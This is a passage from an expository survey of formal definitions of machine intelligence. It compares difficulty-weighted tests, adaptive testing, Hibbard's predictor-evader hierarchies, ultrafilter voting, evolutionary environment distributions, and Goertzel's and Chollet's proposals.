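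The pass mark can matter just as much. Learner S had a value of 0.9 in each of the two button tasks and 0.6 in the hard task, while learner D had 0.85 in each button task and 1.0 in the hard task. Both had 0.8 in the alternation task. With a tolerance of 0.2, both pass all the easy tasks and only D passes the hard one, so D ranks higher under any positive weights because the small difference in speed no longer counts. With a tolerance of 0.1, S passes the button tasks and D fails them, so the order depends on the weights again. The pass mark removes the unfair advantage of a tiny lead on easy tasks only if both agents are on the same side of it.

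### Discriminating power

A good test also needs tasks that distinguish between agents. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails takes time and provides no information about which agents are more able. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures abilities, deals with this through *item response theory*, in which each question has a curve that relates a person's ability to their chance of answering correctly. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) adapts this idea to environments.

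A common form of the curve is

p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b))),

where θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the question, c is the chance of a lucky guess and a determines how steep the curve is. If a is 1.5, b is 3 and c is 0.1, people with abilities of 2 and 4 have chances of about 26% and 84%, so the question separates them well. People with abilities of 7 and 8 both succeed more than 99% of the time. A question's *discriminating power* is the steepness of its curve, and it is high only near the question's own difficulty.

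Psychometricians estimate these curves by giving the questions to people whose ability they already know from other tests. This is somewhat circular and requires a population of test takers. Hernández-Orallo wanted to replace the people with computer-generated policies.

### The cellular-automaton study

Hernández-Orallo tried this in 2013 on very small environments. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that all change together according to a fixed rule. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. He joined 21 cells into a ring and placed an agent on one of them. At each step, the agent could stay or move one cell to the left or right, and could keep, flip or set the content of its cell. Its reward increased with the number of 1s nearby, and closer 1s counted more.

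The policies were programs in a language with six instructions. Hernández-Orallo randomly generated 1,900 programs of up to 20 instructions, added 100 agents that acted at random, and ran each for 300 steps under four of the rules. He estimated the complexity of each program by simplifying and then compressing it. He later repeated the experiment with 9,500 programs and 500 random agents.

The complexity of the simplest best policy was an unreliable measure of difficulty. Under rule 110, it rose from 7 to 15 when the sample grew, because the larger sample contained a better and more complex policy. Hernández-Orallo therefore based difficulty on the number of policies one would have to draw to have an even chance of finding an acceptable one, when simpler policies are more likely to be drawn. The difficulty is the base-2 logarithm of this number. With a tolerance of 25%, a policy is acceptable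 if its result is at least three quarters of the way from the average to the best.

| Rule | No tolerance, 1,900 programs | No tolerance, 9,500 programs | 25% tolerance, 1,900 programs | 25% tolerance, 9,500 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 4.88 | 5.44 | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| 122 | 8.01 | 8.73 | 7.38 | 7.55 |
| 164 | 8.81 | 10.54 | 8.34 | 9.39 |
| 110 | 8.90 | 12.42 | 3.10 | 8.87 |

In the smaller sample, rule 110 is the hardest environment with no tolerance and the easiest with a tolerance of 25%. Many policies did fairly well there but very few came close to the best, which a single difficulty rating would not show.

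Hernández-Orallo considers these estimates more robust than the complexity of the simplest best policy, especially with tolerances of 5% and 10%. That seems right for rules 184 and 122. But with a tolerance of 25%, the estimate for rule 110 rose from 3.10 to 8.87, or from about 9 policies to about 470. This is probably because the best result rose from 0.74 to 0.81, which raised the pass mark from about 0.70 to about 0.75. The best policy in the smaller sample would have failed in the larger one. A difficulty that depends on the best known result can therefore change whenever someone finds a better policy.

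The study gives good evidence that an environment's complexity is a poor guide to its difficulty. Describing any of these environments in full would take thousands of bits, but nearly all of them are the same for every rule, and the rule itself adds at most 8. Other researchers had ranked the same automata by the complexity of the patterns they produce, and that order doesn't match the order of difficulty either. The agents that acted at random were also uninformative, because their results were all close together, while the programs' results varied widely.

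But the study rated environments and didn't rank learners. Its policies were fixed programs in a very limited language, and it tested only four rules. Its results don't show whether weighting by difficulty would improve the ranking of more capable agents.

### A test that adapts to the agent

Even with well-rated tasks, a test that covers every level equally wastes time on tasks that are much too easy or too hard for the agent. Sampling environments by simplicity is worse, because it would draw the same few again and again. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe roughly estimate that 16 or so environments of at most 4 bits would have about 95% of the weight. In 2010 they proposed an adaptive test, which raises the complexity of the environments as the agent succeeds. The examiner can stop the test at any time and still get a score, which is more accurate the longer the test runs. They intended the test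 for any agent, including animals and machines of any speed.

Another of their reasons for adaptive testing is that simple environments reveal little about a capable agent, while complex ones take too long to learn to be a practical starting point. An adaptive test spends most of its time at the levels of complexity where the agent's results are informative.

This works only if the levels are in the right order, and the 2010 test orders them by the complexity of the environments rather than the complexity of their solutions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe themselves point out this weakness. An environment might be simple except after one particular sequence of ten actions, which leads to a very complicated part. With two possible actions per step, only one of the 1,024 sequences leads there. The environment is complex, but an agent will almost certainly meet only the simple part, so promoting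 the agent for succeeding there would be a mistake. Under Hernández-Orallo's later definition, the environment is easy if an agent can get an acceptable reward without entering the complicated part.

An adaptive test may also need to rate individual questions within a task, which is harder than rating the task. Dividing 13,528 by 13,528 looks easier than dividing 1,252 by 626 only to someone who knows the shortcut for dividing a number by itself. A policy could also memorise the answer to any single question. Hernández-Orallo therefore rates a question relative to the whole task. He considers only policies that reach some standard on the whole task with the fewest resources, and rates the question by the least demanding of these that also answers it correctly. This excludes policies that have only memorised one answer.

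Two agents in an adaptive test may face completely different environments, so comparing them depends on the difficulty scale even more than it would in a fixed test. If the scale is wrong, an agent that happened to get tasks rated harder than they are will rank too high.

### How much still depends on the machine

Difficulty is a program length, so it depends on the reference machine used to write the policies. But the invariance theorem is more useful here than for simplicity weights. Hernández-Orallo notes that it gives some stability to complexities that aren't very small, but much less to probabilities, because the smallest complexities determine most of the distribution. A 10-bit change in difficulty moves a task ten levels, while a 10-bit change in complexity multiplies or divides a simplicity weight by 1,024.

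The simplicity weights within each level still depend on the machine, but a single favoured environment can distort the score less. On Hibbard's machine, one chosen environment had half the total weight and determined nearly the whole score. With 200 equally weighted levels, that environment would dominate its own level, but that level would make up only 1/200 of the test. The relative weights of all the other environments would not change.

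Weighting by difficulty also makes it harder for the policy of doing nothing to rank high. Under simplicity weighting, Leike and Hutter found a prior for which no policy could beat doing nothing by more than 0.01. Now suppose the program for doing nothing takes 5 bits on the machine we use for policies. Doing nothing then passes nothing above level 5, however we weight the environments, so it can score at most 5 out of 200.

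A contrived machine can still reverse the order, but it has to affect many levels at once. Suppose the shortest programs on a new machine run the old environments with an added trap that denies all reward to any agent that presses left first. The trap doesn't change the difficulty of a task whose shortest solution presses right first, so trapped tasks would appear throughout the scale. If they have nearly all the weight at each level, a learner that presses left first will fail almost everything. A very short policy that presses right first could then outrank it by passing a few of the lowest levels. Weighting by difficulty therefore doesn't pass the convention test either, though it removes some of the easiest ways to fail it.

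### Finding the simplest policy

One short acceptable policy is enough to prove that a task isn't difficult. To prove that a task has a difficulty of 200 bits, a tester would have to rule out every shorter policy, and there are about 10^60 of them. Some may never finish computing an action, the same obstacle that makes K incomputable. The 200-bit maximum that Hernández-Orallo suggests is therefore far beyond what a tester could verify by exhaustive search.

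Legg and Veness made a similar objection to the C-test when defending their own trial, which sampled programs directly and never had to calculate their complexities. Hernández-Orallo quotes them as saying that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test required running over 2 trillion programs, and that doing the same for the longer programs in their trial would have been completely intractable.

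Hernández-Orallo replies that the work can be done before the test. Psychometricians put most of their effort into preparing questions, and discard those whose difficulty is doubtful or that don't distinguish between test-takers. He would rather give an agent a few tasks of known difficulty than thousands of useless ones. He also proves that his version of universal search eventually finds an acceptable policy, if the tester knows the best result a computable policy can achieve.

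This is a good reply for small tasks, such as letter series and cellular automata. For larger ones, the tester has only an upper limit on the difficulty, based on the simplest policy found so far. The 2013 results suggest that such estimates can be unreliable even in a world of 21 cells. The Legg-Hutter measure is incomputable too, but a tester can sample environments from it without knowing their complexity.

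### What happens to Occam's razor

Legg and Hutter chose simplicity weights so that a test would reward agents for using Occam's razor. They could object that weighting by difficulty removes this reward. The game with the ten-dollar notes shows that the objection is partly justified. Always saying yes earned 1 in the honest game and 0.6 in the deadly one, while refusing only the 13th note earned 0.95 in both. Simplicity weighting ranked the player who always said yes higher.

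With a tolerance of 0.1, the cautious player passes both games, and the player who always says yes passes only the honest one. The cautious player therefore ranks higher on this pair under any positive weights, although nothing in the first twelve rounds justified the refusal. With a tolerance of 0.04, the player who always says yes ranks higher, because nobody can earn the required 0.96 in the deadly game, so it drops out of the test, and only that player passes the honest one.

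Other environments, such as a game that ends at the first refusal, lower the cautious player's score. But always saying yes solves that game, so it belongs to a low difficulty level. If the levels have equal weight, these easy games lose much of the influence that simplicity weighting gave them. To score well, an agent should then expect hard environments more often than it would under Occam's razor.

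Hernández-Orallo's formula keeps the razor within each difficulty level, where simpler environments still have more weight. A tester could also tell the agent the level at the start of each task. Changing the weights of the levels then wouldn't change the agent's best strategy, just as in the test that announced "chess" or "sequence". Telling the agent the level restores the razor completely only if the test also counts values instead of passes, because the pass mark alone was enough to favour the cautious player.

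## Can the ranking rest on something other than simplicity or difficulty?

A tester who weights environments by difficulty still has to decide how much each level counts. Some researchers have tried to avoid such decisions by giving up the weighted average. Others keep the average but base the weights on the world agents live in.

### Passing every environment at a level

In his 2011 paper, Hibbard scores an agent by the highest level it passes in a hierarchy of environments. Every environment plays the same game. In each round, the environment (the *evader*) and the agent (the *predictor*) choose 0 or 1 without seeing each other's choice, and the predictor wins if the digits match. A predictor *learns* an evader if it wins every round after some point, and it passes a level if it learns every evader there.

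In one version, both players are finite-state machines, and level m contains every evader with at most m states. Level 1 has four evaders. One always plays 0, one always plays 1, one copies the predictor's previous digit, and one plays the opposite of that digit. A predictor that repeats the evader's last digit learns the first three but wins only every other round against the fourth, so it fails level 1 and scores 0.

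Hibbard proves that for every level, some predictor passes it. This predictor simulates every evader at that level, eliminates those that would have played a different digit from the one just played, and predicts the next digit of the first evader left on the list. At level 1, with the evaders listed in the order above, the predictor never loses after round 3. Its full score is (1, 3), because Hibbard separates predictors at the same level by how many rounds they need to stop losing. This level 1 predictor fails level 2, which includes an evader that alternates between 1 and 0. The method soon becomes impractical, since there are 256 possible machines with two states and 10 billion with five.

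This measure does better than the Legg-Hutter measure on the relevance test. Lucky first actions earn no credit, and neither does a lookup table that copies AIXI for 90 steps and then repeats one action, because it fails level 1. A slow learner isn't penalized relative to a fast one if it reaches a higher level. The measure also does better on the convention test. The number of states doesn't depend on a universal machine, so nobody can choose a machine that makes a favourite environment count for half the score.

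But an agent that fails one task at a low level gets no credit for higher levels. In the earlier four-level example, agent P passed all the easiest tasks, while agent Q failed a fifth of them but did much better on the hard ones. If agents must pass every task at a level, P scores 1 and Q scores 0. Legg and Hutter's basic learner also scores 0, because it never stops taking occasional random actions, so it ties with an agent that always acts at random. The measure is therefore weaker on the separation and clear-case tests. Hibbard suggests letting a predictor pass if it is right in some fixed share of rounds above one half. That would allow occasional errors, but the predictor would still have to succeed against every evader at the level.

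### Ranking by growth rates

Hibbard's other version uses ordinary programs and sorts evaders by how much computing time they need. Time matters in this game because each player can win by simulating the other. For any computable time limit, some predictor learns every evader that stays within the limit, and some evader escapes every predictor that stays within it. Hibbard takes his limits from a list of functions that programs can calculate using only loops with a preset number of repetitions. Evaders at higher levels may use more time.

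Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, call this list somewhat arbitrary and point out that any other way of measuring how fast functions grow would produce its own ranking. They also concede that one extra level on the original scale gives little information about how much harder the evaders have become.

Real numbers are a poor scale for how fast functions grow. Suppose we give every function a real number, with faster-growing functions getting larger numbers and no upper limit. We could then pick functions with numbers above 1, above 2, above 3 and so on, and construct another function that eventually outgrows each of them. Its number would have to be larger than every whole number, which is impossible. Alexander and Hibbard suspect that real numbers may be a poor scale for intelligence for the same reason. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations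 which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* also questions whether real numbers are enough to measure intelligence. It describes a version of the Legg-Hutter measure on which certain agents all score 0, although some of them outperform others in a certain sense.

One alternative is to rank predictors with ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal is ω. In the slow-growing hierarchy, level ω corresponds to the function n, level ω·2 to 2n and level ω² to n², so a predictor's level gives definite information about the evaders it can learn. The fast-growing hierarchy starts with n + 1 at level 0 and builds each new level by applying the previous one n times, which makes level 1 equal to 2n and level 2 equal to 2^n · n. At n = 10, these are 20 and 10,240. The slow-growing hierarchy makes finer distinctions, while the fast-growing one can rank stronger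 predictors before it runs out of levels and gives all the rest a score of infinity. Both depend on technical choices about how to approach each infinite level, and unusual choices can change the hierarchy drastically.

Alexander and Hibbard also consider big-O notation, which classifies running times while ignoring constant factors. A predictor belongs to the class O(n²) if it learns every evader whose running time eventually stays below some constant multiple of n². If a new machine slows every program down by at most a constant factor, these classes don't change, which helps with the convention test. But big-O doesn't give a complete ranking. Two running times can keep overtaking each other, so each of two predictors may learn a class of evaders that the other doesn't.

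All these rankings are hard to test. Alexander and Hibbard prove that no program can always tell which of two predictors ranks higher on Hibbard's original scale. Sampling doesn't help much either, because a finite number of rounds proves nothing about how a predictor will do in the long run. (Finite-state players are easier, because the two machines must eventually repeat an earlier situation, and from then on the game goes in circles.)

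The game is also very narrow for a measure of general intelligence. Alexander and Hibbard reply that anyone could order a general AI to play it. They admit that an AI might be poor at prediction but very intelligent in other ways, and that one could just as well measure its chess rating. They prefer the prediction game partly because it has no maximum skill level and partly because prediction seems closely tied to intelligence.

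### Letting environments vote

Alexander's 2019 paper, which argued that simple environments decide the Legg-Hutter score, proposes ranking agents by an election instead. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earned more reward there, by any margin, or for a tie. Alexander defends ignoring the margin by pointing out that every environment has a copy with all the rewards multiplied by 10,000, so the size of a lead means little. His method therefore doesn't need to assume, as the Legg-Hutter measure does, that rewards in different environments are commensurable.

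Counting votes doesn't work here, because both agents may win in infinitely many environments. We need a rule that says which sets of environments are large enough to decide an election. An *ultrafilter* is a collection of such sets, or winning blocs, that meets four conditions:

- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- A winning bloc still wins if more voters join it.
- For any set of voters, either that set or the set of all other voters is a winning bloc.
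- The voters that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.

The last condition would be strange in an ordinary election, where two majorities may share only a few voters, but here it makes the ranking consistent. If A beats B in one winning bloc and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment the blocs share, so A ranks above C.

One way to meet all four conditions is to let a single environment decide every election. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, implies that this is the only way when the number of voters is finite. In that case, any rule that respects unanimous votes and compares two candidates only by how voters rank those two must have a dictator, a single voter who decides every election. With infinitely many voters there are other solutions, called *free* ultrafilters, in which no single voter is a winning bloc.

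No finite set of environments can be a winning bloc in a free ultrafilter either. Suppose environments 1, 2 and 3 formed one. Environment 1 alone isn't a winning bloc, so all the others together are. The overlap of these two blocs, environments 2 and 3, would then be a winning bloc too. Removing environment 2 in the same way would leave environment 3 as a dictator, but a free ultrafilter has no dictator.

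Giving each environment one vote has almost the opposite effect to simplicity weighting. Only finitely many environments have a complexity of 100 or less, so an agent could lose in all of them and still rank higher. A small lead on easy tasks can no longer outweigh everything else. But the environments that anyone will ever use in a test also form a finite set, so no amount of testing can provide evidence about which agent ranks higher.

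Alexander favors the definition mainly because it lets him prove general facts, which he calls structural properties, about how the intelligence of related agents compares. Any two agents are either ranked or tied, and adding a third agent never changes how they compare. Another property is that an agent never ranks higher by quitting once it has earned a certain total reward, provided that rewards are never negative and doing nothing earns nothing. He argues that if environments can also punish, whether an agent ranks above its quitting version should depend on how much risk we are willing to accept.

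He also proves a result about teams. Let A⊕B be the agent that acts as A if its first observation is an even number and as B if it is odd. If A ranks above A′ and B ranks above B′, then A⊕B ranks above A′⊕B′. Ranking agents by their average score doesn't guarantee this. Suppose environments that start with an even number and those that start with an odd number have equal total weight. A earns 0.4 in the even ones and 0.9 in the odd ones, while B does the reverse. Both average 0.65 and rank above A′ and B′, which earn 0.5 everywhere. But A⊕B uses each agent where it is weak, so it earns 0.4 everywhere and ranks below A′⊕B′, which earns 0.5.

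The property holds because either the even environments or the odd ones are a winning bloc, so only one member of each team matters. Alexander proves more generally that an agent ties with A or with B if it chooses which one to follow when they first disagree. This is a serious weakness on the clear-case test. In the earlier example, an agent that acted like learner D on the hard task and like learner S everywhere else outscored both. In Alexander's elections, such an agent can never rank above both, even if it beats each of them in infinitely many environments.

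Another disadvantage of free ultrafilters is that, although they exist, mathematicians have proved that nobody can explicitly construct one. The ranking also depends on which one is used, because any infinite set of environments is a winning bloc in some free ultrafilter. If two agents act differently after a shared history, each earns more reward than the other in infinitely many environments, since each agent's buddy environment has endless versions that differ only in irrelevant details. So if every computable environment has a vote, choosing a different free ultrafilter can reverse the order of any such pair. Under some free ultrafilter, every agent even ties, because infinitely many environments give rewards that don't depend on the agent.

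The ultrafilter comparators therefore fail the convention test at least as badly as the Legg-Hutter measure, and some of them fail the separation test too. Alexander accepts that the order depends on the electorate, and suggests that different electorates might measure different kinds of intelligence. He prefers to leave arbitrary choices as a parameter rather than build them into the definition. But someone who uses simplicity weights can say which reference machine they chose, while nobody can write down the free ultrafilter that replaces it.

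### Environments full of other agents

The other approach keeps the average and looks for better weights. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, object that simplicity weighting gives almost no weight to environments that contain other agents, at least on most reference machines. They compare this to designing intelligence tests for Mars, whereas human intelligence evolved among other living things. They also cite a study in which chimpanzees and human children did similarly well on physical problems, but the children did better on social ones.

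They propose the *Darwin-Wallace distribution*, named after the two founders of the theory of evolution by natural selection. It begins with an environment and a fixed number of agents, all drawn at random with simpler ones more likely. At each step, an agent with average reward R, between −1 and 1, dies with probability

δ(1 − R)/2 + ε,

where δ and ε are small constants. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, an agent that averages 0.8 has a 1.1% chance of dying at each step, and one that averages −0.8 has a 9.1% chance. New agents replace the dead ones. From time to time a new environment also replaces the old one while the agents stay, so adaptable agents survive better than specialists. After many steps, the population should contain mostly capable agents, and the agent we want to test has to deal with them.

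This process has no genes or offspring, and all agents have the same body, so only behaviour affects survival. That helps with the relevance test, because a high score requires an agent to predict, compete with and perhaps cooperate with others.

This distribution doesn't help with the convention test, because defining it requires choosing a reference machine for environments, another for agents, the number of agents, the number of steps, and the rates of death and replacement. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that this gives infinitely many definitions, and that the distribution is uncomputable or, in simplified versions, intractable. They also mention that some universal machine might give approximately the same weights directly, though finding it would be much like defining the distribution. Their proposal is in effect an argument for preferring certain reference machines because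 of the environments those machines give more weight to.

For practical use, they suggest replacing evolution with a series of tests, where the agents that do best in one test become part of the environments in the next. The series can continue well beyond human ability. The results could still depend on the history of the population. Suppose an environment rewards agents for pressing the same button as most of the others. If the survivors happen to press left, an agent that always presses left will do well without learning anything.

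### Environments with numbers in them

Hibbard suggests a simpler way to achieve realism in the extended version of his 2008 paper. He would write environments in an ordinary programming language and weight them by program length, within a set minimum and maximum. The minimum would keep a few tiny programs from dominating the score. Actions and observations would be numbers, and programs would have fixed memory and no recursion, so every environment would be finite.

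Numbers let an agent learn from similar cases. Suppose an agent sets a slider between 0 and 1 and earns 1 minus the slider's distance from 0.7. If it earns 0.7 at 0.4 and 0.8 at 0.5, it has good reason to try 0.6. With a row of unrelated buttons, the results for buttons 4 and 5 don't help it predict the result for button 6. Hibbard argues that short programs that mix arithmetic with conditions will mostly respond to actions fairly smoothly, like the slider, as the physical world does.

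This does better on the relevance test, since the agent can generalise from experience. It also does somewhat better on the convention test. A language that programmers already use for other purposes wasn't designed to favour a particular agent, so this rule excludes contrived machines without anyone having to check how they rank agents. But there are many such languages, and the choice among them would change which environments get more weight.

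The test isn't universal, because its upper limit on program length excludes every environment that needs a longer program. Hibbard later criticised Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test, arguing that a finite number of environments can't distinguish agents above some level of intelligence, a criticism that also applies to his own proposal.

### Weighting by what matters

AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defines an agent's *pragmatic general intelligence* as how well it can be expected to achieve goals in environments, given one explicit set of weights for goals and another for environments. The Legg-Hutter measure weights only environments, because each one comes with its own rewards. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) explains that each goal in Goertzel's measure also has its own natural time-scale,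 and that the weights needn't come from simplicity.

Goertzel's measure gives a way to rank Deep Blue against the agent that predicts rows of zeros and ones, a comparison Occam's razor left open. Their order depends on how relevant each task is.

A second version, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, also accounts for the computation an agent uses for each goal. If one agent earns 0.8 with four units of computation and another earns 0.6 with one unit, their scores per unit are 0.2 and 0.6, so the second agent ranks higher. Hibbard finds the idea interesting but thinks it is also useful to know what an agent can achieve however much computation it uses.

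Goertzel's weights can improve results on the relevance and clear-case tests, since a tester can give more weight to tasks that people care about. The result on the convention test depends on where the weights come from. A tester who can choose them freely can still reverse almost any ranking. If the weights represent how often agents meet each situation, people can check them against evidence, which isn't possible for a reference machine, but someone still has to decide how to divide the world into separate environments.

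A specialist can rank high if the weights favor a narrow range of environments, so Goertzel adds a separate measure of how general an agent is. He has also become more doubtful about a single ranking. In Goertzel (2021), he argues that intelligence is open-ended and that no single number or fixed list of numbers can capture it, although we can still measure particular aspects, such as skill at achieving goals.

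### Whether realism costs universality

Legg and Hutter require that a definition of intelligence not be limited to any particular senses, environments or goals. Realistic weights don't have to violate this formally, because Goertzel's weights can be positive for every computable environment, which would make them a universal prior in Leike and Hutter's sense. His earlier proposal, in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), was meant to avoid both too much mathematical generality and too much dependence on humans. It measured intelligence by the simplicity of goals and environments for agents that have bodies and communicate with each other.

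If most of the weight were on our world, an agent designed for a very different one would rank low. Its rank could also change because some tasks had become more common, even if its behaviour stayed the same. These are drawbacks for anyone who wants to compare all possible agents. But simplicity weighting has the same limitation once someone has fixed a reference machine, because an agent then does best if its world is one that the machine describes briefly. Replacing the Legg-Hutter weights with realistic ones therefore loses little universality.

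François Chollet, an AI researcher, goes further in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and rejects the search for a universal scale. He argues, partly from the no-free-lunch theorems, that general intelligence is always general over some range of tasks, and that human intelligence is specialised for the problems humans face. He concludes that a measure should state its scope. He argues that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because designers can produce it by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills within a scope, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise.

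Suppose two systems solve 80% of a set of new puzzles, one after 100 practice puzzles and the other after a million. Chollet would call the first more intelligent if they started with equivalent knowledge. The Legg-Hutter measure would score them equally on these puzzles, since it rates each finished policy without counting the practice or built-in knowledge that produced it. Chollet's approach therefore does better on the relevance test, and it also explains why a chess machine full of its programmers' knowledge might deserve a low rank even when chess is within the scope.

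Chollet's approach makes the convention test harder in one respect, because someone has to measure prior knowledge and experience as well as choose the tasks. His formal definition measures them using Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett (2022) objects that this makes the measure incomputable, and suggests that the measure is also subjective, for the same reason as AIXI. Changing the reference machine can alter how much knowledge a system appears to have started with, and so how efficiently it appears to have learned. If two systems have similar scores, the change could reverse their order even when everyone agrees on the scope.
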